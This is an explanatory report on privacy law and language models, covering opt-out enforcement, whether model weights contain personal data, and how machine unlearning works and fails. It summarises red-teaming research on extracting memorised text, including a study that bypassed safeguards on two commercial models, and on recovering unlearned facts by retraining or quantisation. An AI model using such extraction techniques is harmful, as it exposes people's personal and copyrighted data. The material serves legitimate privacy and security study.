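Companies have often failed to honour the older opt-out from data sales. Ford, for example, did not act on an opt-out form until the person clicked a link in an email. California's privacy agency ruled this step unnecessary, and Ford agreed to pay $375,703, according to Klein Moynihan Turco's *Take CCPA Opt-Outs Seriously!* (2026).

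The state's Attorney General has brought similar cases, which his office describes in *On Data Privacy Day, Attorney General Bonta Focuses on Surveillance Pricing* (2026). When people wanted to opt out, the streaming service Sling TV sent them to its cookie settings, which did not fully stop the sale of their data. It also made logged-in customers enter their name, address, email and phone number, which it already had. Sling TV paid $530,000. The games company Jam City had no compliant opt-out in any of its 21 mobile apps and paid $1.4 million. That settlement, in November 2025, was only the Attorney General's sixth under the act, more than five years after enforcement began.

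Outside tests suggest that these failures were not isolated. In 2025 Consumer Reports visited 40 online retailers with the Global Privacy Control turned on and checked whether the retailers' ads followed its testers to other websites. Twelve appeared to ignore the signal. Hausladen and colleagues (2025), in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*, ran automated checks on 11,708 websites. Fewer than half of the sites that displayed a machine-readable opt-out status changed it after receiving the signal.

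The rules that Ford and Sling TV broke do not apply to a training setting that a company offers voluntarily. But a company that trained on Ana's chats after promising not to could face a claim for deceiving consumers. The Federal Trade Commission warned AI companies in 2024 that quietly changing their terms to allow more uses of data could be unfair or deceptive.

A claim that a company ignored a training opt-out would need evidence, but outsiders cannot watch a company assemble its training data the way Consumer Reports could watch for advertisements. Researchers have developed tests for whether a model was trained on a particular text, but these are far less direct than watching data leave a website.

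The training-data summaries required by California's AB 2013 do little to fill this gap. They cover any generative AI system that a developer has offered to Californians since 2022. Developers must describe the data's sources, when they collected it, whether they bought or licensed any of it, and whether it includes personal information. The law sets no penalty of its own.

Meta's published summary follows the same list of topics. Meta says its data may include names and other details that people share publicly or in AI chats. It also says it bought or licensed some datasets, but it does not name the sellers. It gives no collection dates because it adds data continuously. Ana can learn from the summary that her posts may be in the training data, which is about as much as she would learn under Connecticut's disclosure duty. AB 2013 does not require a developer to report how many people have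 refused training, or to show that it left their data out.

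## Whether a trained model contains personal data

Most of the settings and forms that companies offer affect only future training, not models that have already trained on Ana's data. If a model's weights contain her personal data, keeping and running the model means processing that data, and her rights to object or to have data deleted can apply to the model itself. If they don't, her rights cover only the stored text. Whether the weights contain her data depends partly on how models retain text and partly on what each law counts as containing data.

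### Memorising, learning a pattern and guessing

Suppose a neighbourhood newsletter prints Ana's home telephone number, which begins with Fresno's area code, 559. A model training on the newsletter lowers its loss by predicting the number correctly. It can learn the area code from any page about Fresno, so predicting that part is ordinary pattern learning. Nothing else in the data helps with the other seven digits, so the loss on them can fall only if the weights encode those particular digits, which is memorisation.

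Unusual text therefore needs storage of its own, while a sentence like "We open at nine" needs almost none. Repetition matters because training adjusts the weights every time a passage comes up. If the newsletter appears once, the weights move slightly and later passages may push them back. If 300 websites copy it, the weights move 300 times in much the same direction.

A model can also output a true fact about Ana that was never in its training data. If everyone at her former employer has an email address of the form firstname.surname, the model can guess hers from her name. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence of memorisation when the prompt contains enough clues. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) re-examines reports of leaked personal data using a framework that controls for such clues.

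Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, turned the distinction between memorising and generalising into a measurement. They compare the trained model with a reference model that stands in for general knowledge. For any piece of text, each model gives a probability *p*, and

memorised bits = log₂ (*p* under the trained model ÷ *p* under the reference model)

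or zero if the trained model does no better than the reference. Suppose the reference model is sure of the area code but has to guess the other seven digits, so it gives Ana's number a probability of one in ten million. If the trained model gives it one in two, the weights hold about 22 bits about her number.

### How much the weights can hold

To measure how much a model can memorise, Morris and colleagues trained small models, with 100,000 to 20 million weights, on random strings of 64 tokens. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so anything a model retains about them is memorised. The models memorised small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total amount memorised stopped rising at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of each weight raised the average only from 3.51 bits to 3.83.

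The team then used real web text with duplicates carefully removed. The models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full, then memorised less of each passage and learned more general patterns. The team also gave the models the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether they could complete it. They always could when the training set was very small, but with large training sets the success rate fell to the rate for unseen passages, so the remaining successes came from general knowledge of language.

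The 3.6-bit figure depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a similar method to another family of models, in 96 training runs, and found only about 0.8 bits per weight. Morris and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of around 2.

Developers can reasonably argue from these numbers that one recent model, which has 8 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, cannot contain its training data as a whole. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could hold about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens. But this is an average, and memorisation is uneven. The same 29 billion bits could hold more than a billion telephone numbers at 22 bits each, and even 0.8 bits per weight would be enough for nearly 300 million. These estimates extrapolate from much smaller models, but they show that a model's size is not enough to tell whether it contains Ana's number.

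### What researchers have extracted

The usual test for memorised text is to give a model the beginning of a training document and see whether it produces the rest. The benchmark in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) supplies 50 tokens and checks the next 50. The paper also uses a stricter notion, k-eidetic memorisation, which counts a text only if it can be extracted and appears in at most *k* training examples. A low *k* is more worrying for privacy because a passage found in only one training document may exist nowhere else, whereas a famous speech probably appears in thousands.

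Books have given the clearest results. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 3,000 experiments with 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, either in whole or in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some books entirely. Given the first few words of the first Harry Potter novel, it produced nearly the whole text.

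Commercial models can retain books too. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested four models, all since replaced by newer versions. The researchers asked each model to complete a short phrase from the start of a book and, if that worked, kept asking it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 did this without any workaround. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did it only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards, and extraction did not always succeed. So when a model won't recite a text, that is poor evidence that its weights don't contain it.

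Ana's details are harder to extract than the text of a bestseller, which appears in many copies and quotations. The experiments on personal data mostly use older open models. In *Private Memorization Editing* (2025), researchers gave the model GPT-J the text that came just before an email address in its training data, and on average it produced the right address about 16% of the time. A smaller model, GPT Neo 1.3B, produced 96 addresses when the prompt was 50 tokens long and almost twice as many at 200 tokens. When the researchers tried to get addresses by association, without the original text, they recovered at most 68.

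Someone who already has the paragraph before Ana's address can extract the address from a model more easily than someone who knows only her name, and the second person is the more likely threat. However, *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026), which studied how model size, training stage and prompt length affect such leaks, concludes that malicious people can obtain personal information without complex attacks.

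### Hamburg's case that a model stores no personal data

The best-known argument that a language model contains no personal data is in the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024). The paper argues that a tokeniser cuts the name "Mia Müller" into "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", none of which refers to anybody, and that the weights record only how fragments tend to follow one another. In cases where the EU's Court of Justice found personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, the data served to point to a person or that person's property. The paper concludes that fragments and their relationships don't do this, so they do not "relate" to anyone in the GDPR's sense.

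This premise is the weakest part of the argument. A single weight refers to nobody, but neither does a single letter of the alphabet, and a note giving Ana's address is still about her. The test should be whether someone can recover information about a person from the weights taken together. Llama 3.1 70B contains only numbers, yet a prompt of a few words is enough to make it reproduce a novel. The paper is right that nobody could ever reconstruct the full training set from a model, but a file contains personal data if it holds even one fact about one identifiable person.

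Hamburg also disputes that the extraction experiments show a model contains personal data. It argues that a model can produce text that matches its training data by coincidence, and that deliberate attacks take expertise and time. Checking the results also requires access to the training data, which developers rarely publish. Under the Court of Justice's case law, a way of identifying someone counts only if it is lawful and doesn't take disproportionate effort. One research team reported spending only $200 on an attack, but Hamburg points out that this covered 25 million queries and didn't include the team's expertise or the work of comparing the output with nine terabytes of text.

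The point about coincidence is sound, and the results on deduplicated text support it. The point about effort is less convincing. Someone who wants Ana's telephone number can check it by calling, without proving that it came from the training data. The effort required also differs between models, as the book experiments showed, so it cannot justify the claim that no language model stores personal data.

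The authority infers from its thesis that people's rights apply only to a chatbot's inputs and outputs. If a company's chatbot gives a false answer about someone, that person can ask the company to correct or erase the answer, but not to change the model. Training on personal data must still comply with the GDPR, but a developer's violation during training does not by itself make a company's later use of the model unlawful.

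The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection notes that Denmark's regulator took a similar view in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report. Germany's federal regulator, the BfDI, appears to disagree. When it opened a consultation on AI models in July 2025, it stated that they can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim (BfDI, 2025). The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) takes a middle position. It argues that a model contains only the few personal details that it memorised because they occurred often. Retrieving them requires a suitable prompt, and whether anyone is likely to use one depends on the application. This view is closer to the experimental results than Hamburg's thesis, although frequency isn't the only reason a model retains text.

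### The European Data Protection Board's anonymity test

Five months after Hamburg's paper, the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejected the idea that the same answer applies to every model. It accepts that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters as mathematical objects, and that information can relate to a person even in encoded form. A model built to provide personal data, such as one fine-tuned to imitate somebody's voice, can never be anonymous.

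Any other model trained on personal data is anonymous only if, for every person whose data the developer used, both the likelihood that somebody could extract that data directly from the model and the likelihood that somebody could obtain it through queries, deliberately or by accident, are insignificant. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account cost, time and available technology. They may reach different conclusions about a model that only a company's staff can use and one that anybody can download.

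This test fits the evidence better than Hamburg's thesis because memorisation varies so much between models and between texts. It also requires the developer to give the regulator documents and test results showing that the model is anonymous, so Ana does not have to extract any data herself.

The test is difficult for a general-purpose model to pass. Its training data may mention hundreds of millions of people, and the likelihood of obtaining personal data must be insignificant for each of them, so one easily retrieved telephone number could be enough to fail. Testing cannot rule this out because, as the EDPB notes, a model that withstands known attacks has shown resistance only to those attacks. A developer that blocks personal details in its chatbot's answers reduces the likelihood of obtaining them through queries, but not the likelihood of extracting them from the model itself if people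 can download the weights.

The test also judges the model as a whole, so a finding that it is not anonymous does not settle whether it contains a given person's data. Suppose a regulator finds that a model is not anonymous because it reproduces personal data about Ana's neighbour. The GDPR then applies to the model, but Ana's right to erasure covers only data about her. She would still have to find out, or persuade the regulator to find out, whether the weights contain any.

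### California's amendment and Alabama's missing exemption

California's legislature addressed the question in Assembly Bill 1008, a 2024 amendment on AI systems "capable of outputting personal information" that took effect on 1 January 2025, according to EPIC's *California Legislative Session Roundup*. The amendment groups these systems with compressed and encrypted files as "abstract digital formats", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?* Mondaq's *California legislature clarifies privacy obligations for AI models* reports that the bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, likened language models to data compression and warned that, without the amendment, a business could use one to compress personal data.

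Compression is a good comparison for memorised passages. Morris and colleagues accordingly define memorisation as the number of bits a model saves in encoding a text. The comparison poorly describes everything else a model learns, because most of the training data cannot be recovered from the model.

An earlier version of the bill named "the model weights of artificial neural networks" as a possible format for personal information, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The enacted wording depends instead on what a system can output, which changes the result in some cases. A chatbot that finds Ana's address by searching the web can output it even if the weights contain nothing about her. If the weights hold her address but a filter reliably blocks it, the developer could argue that the system as a whole is not capable of outputting it. The statute also sets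 no threshold for how likely the output must be. If a model would produce her address once in a billion answers, that likelihood might be insignificant under the Board's test, but it is unclear whether the model would fall under the Californian statute.

The earlier version would also have taken the newspaper page out of the exemption for public information, because it did not treat information gathered from websites by automated mass extraction as "publicly available". The enacted bill left that provision out, so the exemption still covers the page.

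Alabama considered the reverse approach. A version of its privacy act, House Bill 351, exempted AI models as long as they held no identifiable personal data and nobody could extract any from them. Governor Kay Ivey signed the act in April 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Alabama Enacts Comprehensive Consumer Data Privacy Law* (2026), but law firms disagree about whether the final text kept the exemption. McDermott's *Alabama sends consumer privacy bill to governor* lists it, while Herzog's *Alabama Joins States Enacting Comprehensive Privacy Law* (2026) reports that legislators removed it. Herzog's account is more likely to be correct because it compares the two versions, so a developer would be unwise to rely on the exemption.

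The exemption would have changed little for models that met its condition, because a privacy law would not apply to a model that contains no personal data. Its main effect would have been to imply that the act covers a model from which someone can extract personal data. Without the exemption, Alabama's courts would have to decide whether the act covers such a model from the general definition of personal data.

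### The copyright cases in Munich and London

Courts have faced a similar question in copyright law, where it matters whether a model contains a copy of a work. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that memorising the lyrics in the model was itself reproduction, separate from showing them to a user (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*). The court found that the EU's copyright exception for text and data mining covered preparing the training data, but not the memorisation.

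OpenAI's models held the lyrics only as probability values spread across many parameters. According to the law firm CMS, the court considered this irrelevant because the model could still produce recognisable lyrics. The court found that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed in the models" and that it did not need to decide how memorisation works in detail (Taylor Wessing, 2025). This is the opposite of Hamburg's reasoning about tokens.

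A few days earlier, England's High Court had rejected a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, which makes an image generator. The court ruled that the model was not an "infringing copy", because its weights do not contain or reproduce the works, according to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*.

Critics of the Munich ruling similarly argue that nobody can open a saved model and read a song in it, because it holds a compressed statistical representation of patterns (Wolters Kluwer, *Copyright in Formaldehyde*). But nobody can read a song in an MP3 file either without software to decode it. The Munich court likened the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which discard detail, when it ruled against the AI music company Suno on 31 July 2026 (The Freelance, *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright*, 2026). It held Suno liable for damages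 (Rath, *Klage der Gema*, 2026).

Suno argued that its model was too small to store its training data. According to Conventus Law, this failed because GEMA claimed only that the model had memorised six works, and research links memorisation to how often a work appears in the training set. The court also decided that a model can reproduce a work without holding an exact copy if its parameters contain part of the work's content, beyond the general patterns a model normally extracts.

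These rulings are not final. OpenAI decided to appeal the German ruling, and its early arguments focus on whether memorisation counts as reproduction (Preiss and Hersey, 2025, *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'*). Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*).

The EU's Court of Justice may not settle the issue soon. In its first case on generative AI, a Hungarian publisher is suing Google over the Gemini chatbot. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, recommended that they decline to answer the two questions about training because there was no evidence that Google had trained on the publisher's articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He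 discusses training anyway, including the trained model itself, in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), but warns that some of his views on hypothetical matters are provisional.

A copyright ruling would not decide the privacy question, because copyright protects the way an author expresses something, while data protection law covers the information. If strangers could learn from a model that Ana has diabetes, the model might contain her personal data without containing a copy of anything she wrote. So the English ruling gives Hamburg less support than it seems to. The Munich rulings are more useful to Ana, because they reject the argument that information spread across parameters is not in the model.

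### What withdrawal requires after training

Suppose Ana, who lives in Dublin, consents to a chatbot company training on her conversations. The company trains a model on them in April, and she withdraws her consent in June. Under Article 7(3) of the GDPR, the April training remains lawful, but the company must leave her chats out of new training. Under Article 17, it will usually have to erase the stored copies too.

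What happens to the April model depends on whether it contains her data.

| Position | When a model contains Ana's data | What her withdrawal or deletion request can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg's regulator | Never | The stored text, her prompts and the chatbot's answers |
| European Data Protection Board | When the likelihood of obtaining her data is more than insignificant | The stored text and the model |
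| California's act since 2025 | When the system can output her data | The stored text and arguably the model, with exceptions |

On Hamburg's view, the company can run the April model indefinitely, but on the Board's view, running a model that contains her data is processing that continues after June. Article 7 protects what the company did in April, but the company would need another legal basis for what it does in July. That would most likely be legitimate interest, and Ana could then object. If she succeeded, the company would have to erase her data from the model. The GDPR does not specify how, and it is disputed whether changing the weights or merely blocking certain answers would be enough.

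The EDPB considered unlawful training, but not lawful training followed by a withdrawal. If the company that trained the model unlawfully keeps using it, and the model contains personal data, regulators must judge case by case how far the original illegality affects that use. A different company that deploys the model should first check how the developer obtained the data, and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement. If the developer makes the model anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to its operation, even though the training was unlawful. By the same logic, a company could answer Ana's withdrawal by showing that nobody can get her data out of the model.

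In California, Ana would use the deletion right, because she never had to consent. If the model can output what she wrote, Assembly Bill 1008 supports the argument that the company also holds her personal information in the model. The exception for solely internal uses might still protect a model that only the company's engineers use. The act does not describe how to delete a person's data from a model.

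The chance that a model has memorised Ana's data differs across the four routes. Her chats usually occur once, which makes memorisation unlikely, but she may have typed her address into dozens of them. Her chats are also likely to be used for fine-tuning, and the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection acknowledges that fine-tuned models occasionally reproduce training data. Her friends-only posts are similarly unlikely to be memorised unless other people copied them. Her purchase history contains details that no general pattern can predict, and it may appear in several files if more than one broker sold it.

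The newspaper page is the most likely of the four to be in the weights, because other websites may have copied it and search engines made it easy to find. Ana can object to its use in Europe, but California's exemption for public information gives her no right to have it removed, even if the model reliably reproduces it.

Ana can run a crude version of the researchers' test because she has the text of her own chats and can look up the newspaper page. She can type the first few sentences of either into the chatbot and see whether it continues them correctly. If the continuation is correct and too specific to be a guess, and the chatbot was not searching the web, she has good evidence for a complaint. If the chatbot does not continue the text correctly, she has learned very little, because a safeguard may have blocked the answer or a longer prompt might have worked.

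## Removing one person's data from a trained model

Suppose a European regulator decides that a chatbot's weights contain Ana's telephone number and orders the developer to remove it. Because the weights hold no separate record to delete, the only method certain to work is to replace the model with one trained without her data. This is very expensive for a large model, and the developer may have to do it again when the next request arrives. Research on cheaper ways of unlearning grew largely out of deletion rights such as Article 17 of the GDPR.

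### What unlearning has to achieve

Two training runs on the same data produce different weights, partly because the software processes the records in random order. A definition of unlearning therefore can't require a model to match one particular retrained model. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran et al., 2019) compares distributions of models instead. If a developer trains on everyone's data, unlearns Ana's, and repeats the whole process many times, the result is a distribution of models, some more likely than others. Training many times without Ana's data gives another distribution. The definition requires the two distributions to be identical, so that nobody could tell from the finished model which process produced it.

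He, Yang and Chang (2025), in *Beyond Uniform Deletion*, use a looser standard called certified unlearning. For any set of possible models,

chance that unlearning gives a model in the set ≤ e^ε × chance that retraining does + δ

and the same must hold with unlearning and retraining swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical. If ε is 0.1, unlearning can make any outcome at most about 11% more likely than retraining would, apart from the small allowance δ.

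Both definitions apply to records rather than to the facts in them. If Ana's sister also wrote about the bakery, a model retrained without Ana's posts meets the definition even though it may still answer questions about the bakery. A developer that wants the model to reveal nothing about Ana must find every record that mentions her. *ICCU* (2026), which studies how to unlearn invented authors, notes that forgetting one author means removing the name, birthplace, parents and works together. The chatbot's maker can find Ana's own chats through her account, but it would have much more trouble finding every website that copied the newspaper page about her.

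### Retraining only part of the model

Bourtoule and colleagues propose a training method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) that limits in advance how far one person's data can spread. The developer splits the data into parts called shards, for example 20 of them, and puts each record in only one. It then trains a separate model on each shard, with no exchange between models. To answer a question, the system combines the 20 models' votes. If Ana's records are in shard 7 and she withdraws, the developer deletes them and retrains only that shard's model. The other 19 never trained on her data, so the result is as good as retraining everything. Researchers call this exact unlearning.

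Slicing can reduce the retraining work further, by up to a third on average. Within each shard, the developer adds the data in stages and saves a copy of the weights before each stage, so it can restart from the last copy that predates Ana's records.

One request therefore means retraining a twentieth of the system at most. The saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. If the developer handles 100 requests one by one, it retrains 100 shards, which is as much work as training the whole system five times. If it collects them and handles them together, each shard escapes a given request with probability 19/20, so

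share of shards to retrain = 1 − (19/20)^100 ≈ 99.4%

| Random requests in one batch | Share of the 20 shards to retrain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 60 | 95% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

Bourtoule and colleagues find that sharding stops saving time once the requests outnumber the shards by about three to one, or 60 requests for 20 shards. Using more shards would raise that limit, but each model would train on less data. With more than 20 shards, accuracy fell by more than five percentage points even on simple tasks. On a dataset of shopping records, the method with 20 shards and 50 slices handled eight requests 4.63 times faster than full retraining and lost less than two points of accuracy. On ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, it was only 1.36 times faster for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by 19 points, counting an answer as right if the correct category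 was among the top five guesses.

The team argues that this is enough in practice because Google's experience with the right to be forgotten suggests about one request per million records. The rate may be higher for a right that is easy to use. If one in a thousand of the 550,000 Californians on the state's data broker deletion platform asked a chatbot's developer to unlearn their chats, the developer would receive 550 requests, far more than 20 shards can usefully handle.

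SISA is harder to apply to chatbots. A developer must choose it before training and cannot convert an existing model to it. Running 20 language models to produce each answer would be expensive, and each would have trained on only a twentieth of the text. On a smaller photograph dataset with 10 shards, Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the loss of accuracy to under one point by starting from a model trained on public data and sharding only the later training. This could work for Ana's chats, because the developer could keep each account's conversations in one shard during fine-tuning. It would not help with the newspaper page, which is in the unsharded public data.

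The guarantee also assumes that people's deletion requests do not depend on what the model does. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that the guarantee can fail when they do. If Ana asks for deletion because the chatbot repeated her address, her request depends partly on how the developer happened to divide the data, and the simple proof no longer works. The paper restores the guarantee by assigning each record to each shard independently, so a record may be in several shards or none, but this requires more retraining.

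### Changing the weights that already exist

Most research on language models tries to avoid retraining by adjusting the finished weights, an approach called approximate unlearning. The simplest method is gradient ascent, which runs training backwards on the text to be forgotten. To make the model forget Ana's telephone number, the developer moves each weight in the direction that raises the loss:

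new weight = old weight + (step size × slope of the loss on her text)

Each step lowers the probability *p* that the model gives to her number. Suppose *p* for the seven digits after the area code starts at 0.5, which is a loss of 0.7. A model that had never trained on the number would have to guess, giving it a probability of about one in ten million and a loss of about 16. The developer should stop at that loss, but it doesn't know where that is without a retrained model for comparison. If it stops early, part of the number remains in the model. If it continues, the loss can rise without limit, and the number becomes so improbable that anyone who examines the probabilities could infer that it was removed.

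Unlimited steps also damage everything else the model does. Gradient difference deals with this by adding a second goal:

total loss = −(loss on Ana's text) + α × (loss on text to keep)

The developer lowers this total in the usual way. A larger α protects the model's other abilities and weakens the forgetting.

Negative preference optimisation slows the backward steps as the text fades. It adapts a technique that trains chatbots on people's preferences between two answers, and treats Ana's text as a rejected answer with no preferred one beside it. Xie, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality*, describe it as gradient ascent with an adaptive weighting. In its standard form, the method multiplies each step by

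2*r*^β ÷ (1 + *r*^β)

where *r* is the current probability of the text divided by its original probability, and β is a setting. At the start *r* is 1 and the step has its full size. With β set to 1, once the probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value, the step is only 18% as large. The model therefore deteriorates more slowly, although the developer must still decide when to stop.

Another family of methods edits the model's internal representations, or activations, which are the long lists of numbers that each layer computes from a prompt and passes to the next layer. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) adjusts the weights in a few layers so that prompts about the unwanted subject produce scrambled activations, while activations for other prompts stay close to the originals. RMU was designed to remove hazardous knowledge, such as how to make weapons, so it is better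 suited to removing a subject than a person.

A developer can also train the model on wrong answers. This is a poor choice for Ana because the chatbot might then give people a false address for her, and the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate.

These methods usually need a copy of the text to be forgotten. Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, point out that a company which collects requests and processes them in batches may have to keep Ana's chats for months after she asked it to delete them, and a data breach could expose them in the meantime. Their alternative, RELOAD, stores only the combined slope of the loss over all the training data, which the developer records at the end of training. Subtracting the slope over everyone else's data leaves the slope for Ana's:

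slope for her data = slope for all data − slope for remaining data

The developer takes one backward step with the result, resets the weights most closely tied to the person's data, and trains the model briefly on the remaining data. On a model with 7 billion weights, this method unlearned an invented person in under eight minutes and reset less than 7% of the weights.

Some approximate methods come with a mathematical proof that the result is close to that of retraining. One method, by He and colleagues, estimates in one step where the weights would have settled without the deleted records, then adds random noise to hide the remaining difference. The proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss function, which language models do not have. For chatbots, the evidence that approximate unlearning works comes from tests.

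### Whether forgotten facts come back

Two benchmarks from 2024 shaped tests of unlearning. TOFU contains questions and answers about invented authors, so a model can learn about them only from the benchmark's data. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) explains that researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors, make it unlearn some of them, and compare the result with a model that never trained on those authors. MUSE uses news articles and books, and scores an unlearning method on six criteria, including whether the model still reproduces the text, whether an outsider can tell that the model once trained on it, and how well the method handles repeated removal requests.

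A model can do well on such benchmarks while the information remains in its weights. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removal more strictly. Under its definition, Ana's house number has been removed only if the weights after unlearning would not differ in any predictable way had the number been 14 instead of 12.

They tested this by trying to bring the facts back. They took facts that a model should have forgotten and divided them into five groups of 157, choosing facts that do not help anyone guess the others. After unlearning all five groups, they briefly retrained the model on four of them and asked it about the fifth. Retraining could not have taught it the answers in the fifth group, so any recovery meant that they were still in the weights. The score is

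recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion weights, and tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. On facts the model had learned in pretraining, such as the years of major twentieth-century events, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. Accuracy usually recovered even when the researchers unlearned so aggressively that the model's other abilities suffered.

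Deeb and Roger got a different result when they fine-tuned the model on invented names and birth years and repeated the test. RMU still left most of the information recoverable, but the recovery rate was under 35% for the other two methods. That is close to what guessing would give, since the questions were multiple choice and a model that had never trained on the birth years scored up to 31%. Removal may therefore work better for Ana's chats, which a developer is likely to use in fine-tuning, than for the newspaper page, which it probably used in pretraining.

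The encouraging result comes from a single dataset, and another of their experiments shows that fine-tuned facts can survive unlearning. They trained only the first half of a model's layers on the birth years and let unlearning change only the second half, so the facts had to remain in the weights. Accuracy on the birth years targeted for unlearning fell from 98% to 35%, but retraining quickly raised it to 83%. A developer who checked only the model's answers after unlearning would have thought it had mostly worked.

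This kind of recovery requires access to the model's weights or to a service for fine-tuning it, as well as some other facts that the developer tried to remove. Ana's former colleague could not do it through an ordinary chatbot.

People who run a downloaded model on their own computer often store each weight with fewer digits to save memory, which engineers call quantisation. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that this can reverse unlearning, even when no one is trying to recover the removed data. With unlearning methods designed to protect the model's other abilities, models retained 21% of the targeted knowledge on average, and 83% after their weights were compressed to 4 bits each. Compressing them to 8 bits made little difference.

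Rounding a model's weights to four bits can undo careful unlearning, because careful unlearning moves each weight only slightly. Suppose it moves one weight from 0.42 to 0.44. Four bits allow only 16 different values, and if those values are 0.1 apart, both weights round to 0.4 and the change disappears. Eight bits allow 256 values, so the two weights usually remain distinct. A developer can make larger changes that survive rounding, but they do more damage to the rest of what the model has learned.

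Later work has not resolved this conflict. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey from January, concludes that selective forgetting is possible but that most methods involve trade-offs among practicality, completeness and robustness. *PrivUn* (2026), which examines the unlearning of private data, also reports "shallow forgetting".

### Many requests in a row

Most early tests made one request, but a company with millions of users would receive requests every day. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning for language models, warns that a model often loses more than 3% of its usefulness with each request. Even at exactly 3%, a model would keep only

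0.97^20 ≈ 54%

of its original performance after 20 requests, and 5% after 100. Real losses need not compound so regularly, but experiments confirm that they accumulate.

*Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares unlearning several sets of data in sequence with unlearning each set separately from the original model, after adjusting both procedures to forget roughly equally well. Unlearning in sequence damages the model more, and the damage per request grows because each round starts from a model that earlier rounds have weakened.

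Newer methods do less damage to the model, sometimes by forgetting less. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) tested four consecutive unlearning requests on MUSE's news articles. With SimNPO, a variant of negative preference optimisation, the model lost 37.1% of the knowledge it was supposed to keep. It lost only 3.0% with an added step that separates the internal representations of the text to forget from those of the text to keep. But with this step, the forgetting score fell by 28.1% over the four requests, while it rose with SimNPO alone. The two methods finished with similar overall results. With a weaker setting of the added step, the model collapsed at the third request.

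Other methods have done better. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) removed 400 TOFU questions in five rounds of 80. Its method stayed close to a retrained model on the forgotten questions throughout and kept a decent score on the rest. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (October 2026) found that two earlier methods for repeated requests could not maintain both forgetting and usefulness. Its own method, which restricts each update to directions that should not undo earlier deletions, outperformed the two earlier methods. These tests cover only a few rounds and often use invented people, so they do not show what happens after thousands of requests from real users, whose chats overlap with everyone else's.

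A developer could avoid the sequence of updates by returning to the original model each time and unlearning every request to date in one batch, an option *SoK* considers. The developer would then have to keep the original model, with Ana's data still in it, and usually also the text that she and everyone else had asked it to delete. Collecting requests into monthly rounds is a compromise that reduces the number of updates but makes Ana wait.

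### Deletions that expose information

Even perfect unlearning can reveal something about the person whose data is removed. Suppose a shop publishes its customers' total spending before and after Ana withdraws. Subtracting the second total from the first gives her exact spending. He et al. note that the same risk exists for retrained models if an attacker can use both the old version and the new one. A developer that publishes its weights cannot rule this out, because people who downloaded the old version still have it.

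Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, worked out from the new version alone which category of images a developer had removed from small image models. Unlearning can therefore leave its own traces. The result does not show that an outsider could identify Ana, because a category such as one digit is much larger than one person's chats.

Deleting one person's data can also expose people who did not ask for deletion. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a median, the middle value in an ordered list. Suppose five people give a website their salaries of $30,000, $40,000, $50,000, $60,000 and $70,000, and the site publishes the median, $50,000. Ana, who earns $70,000, then deletes her entry. With four salaries left, the site publishes the lower of the two middle ones, $40,000. Ana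 has now learned another person's salary, which she could not have learned if she had kept her entry.

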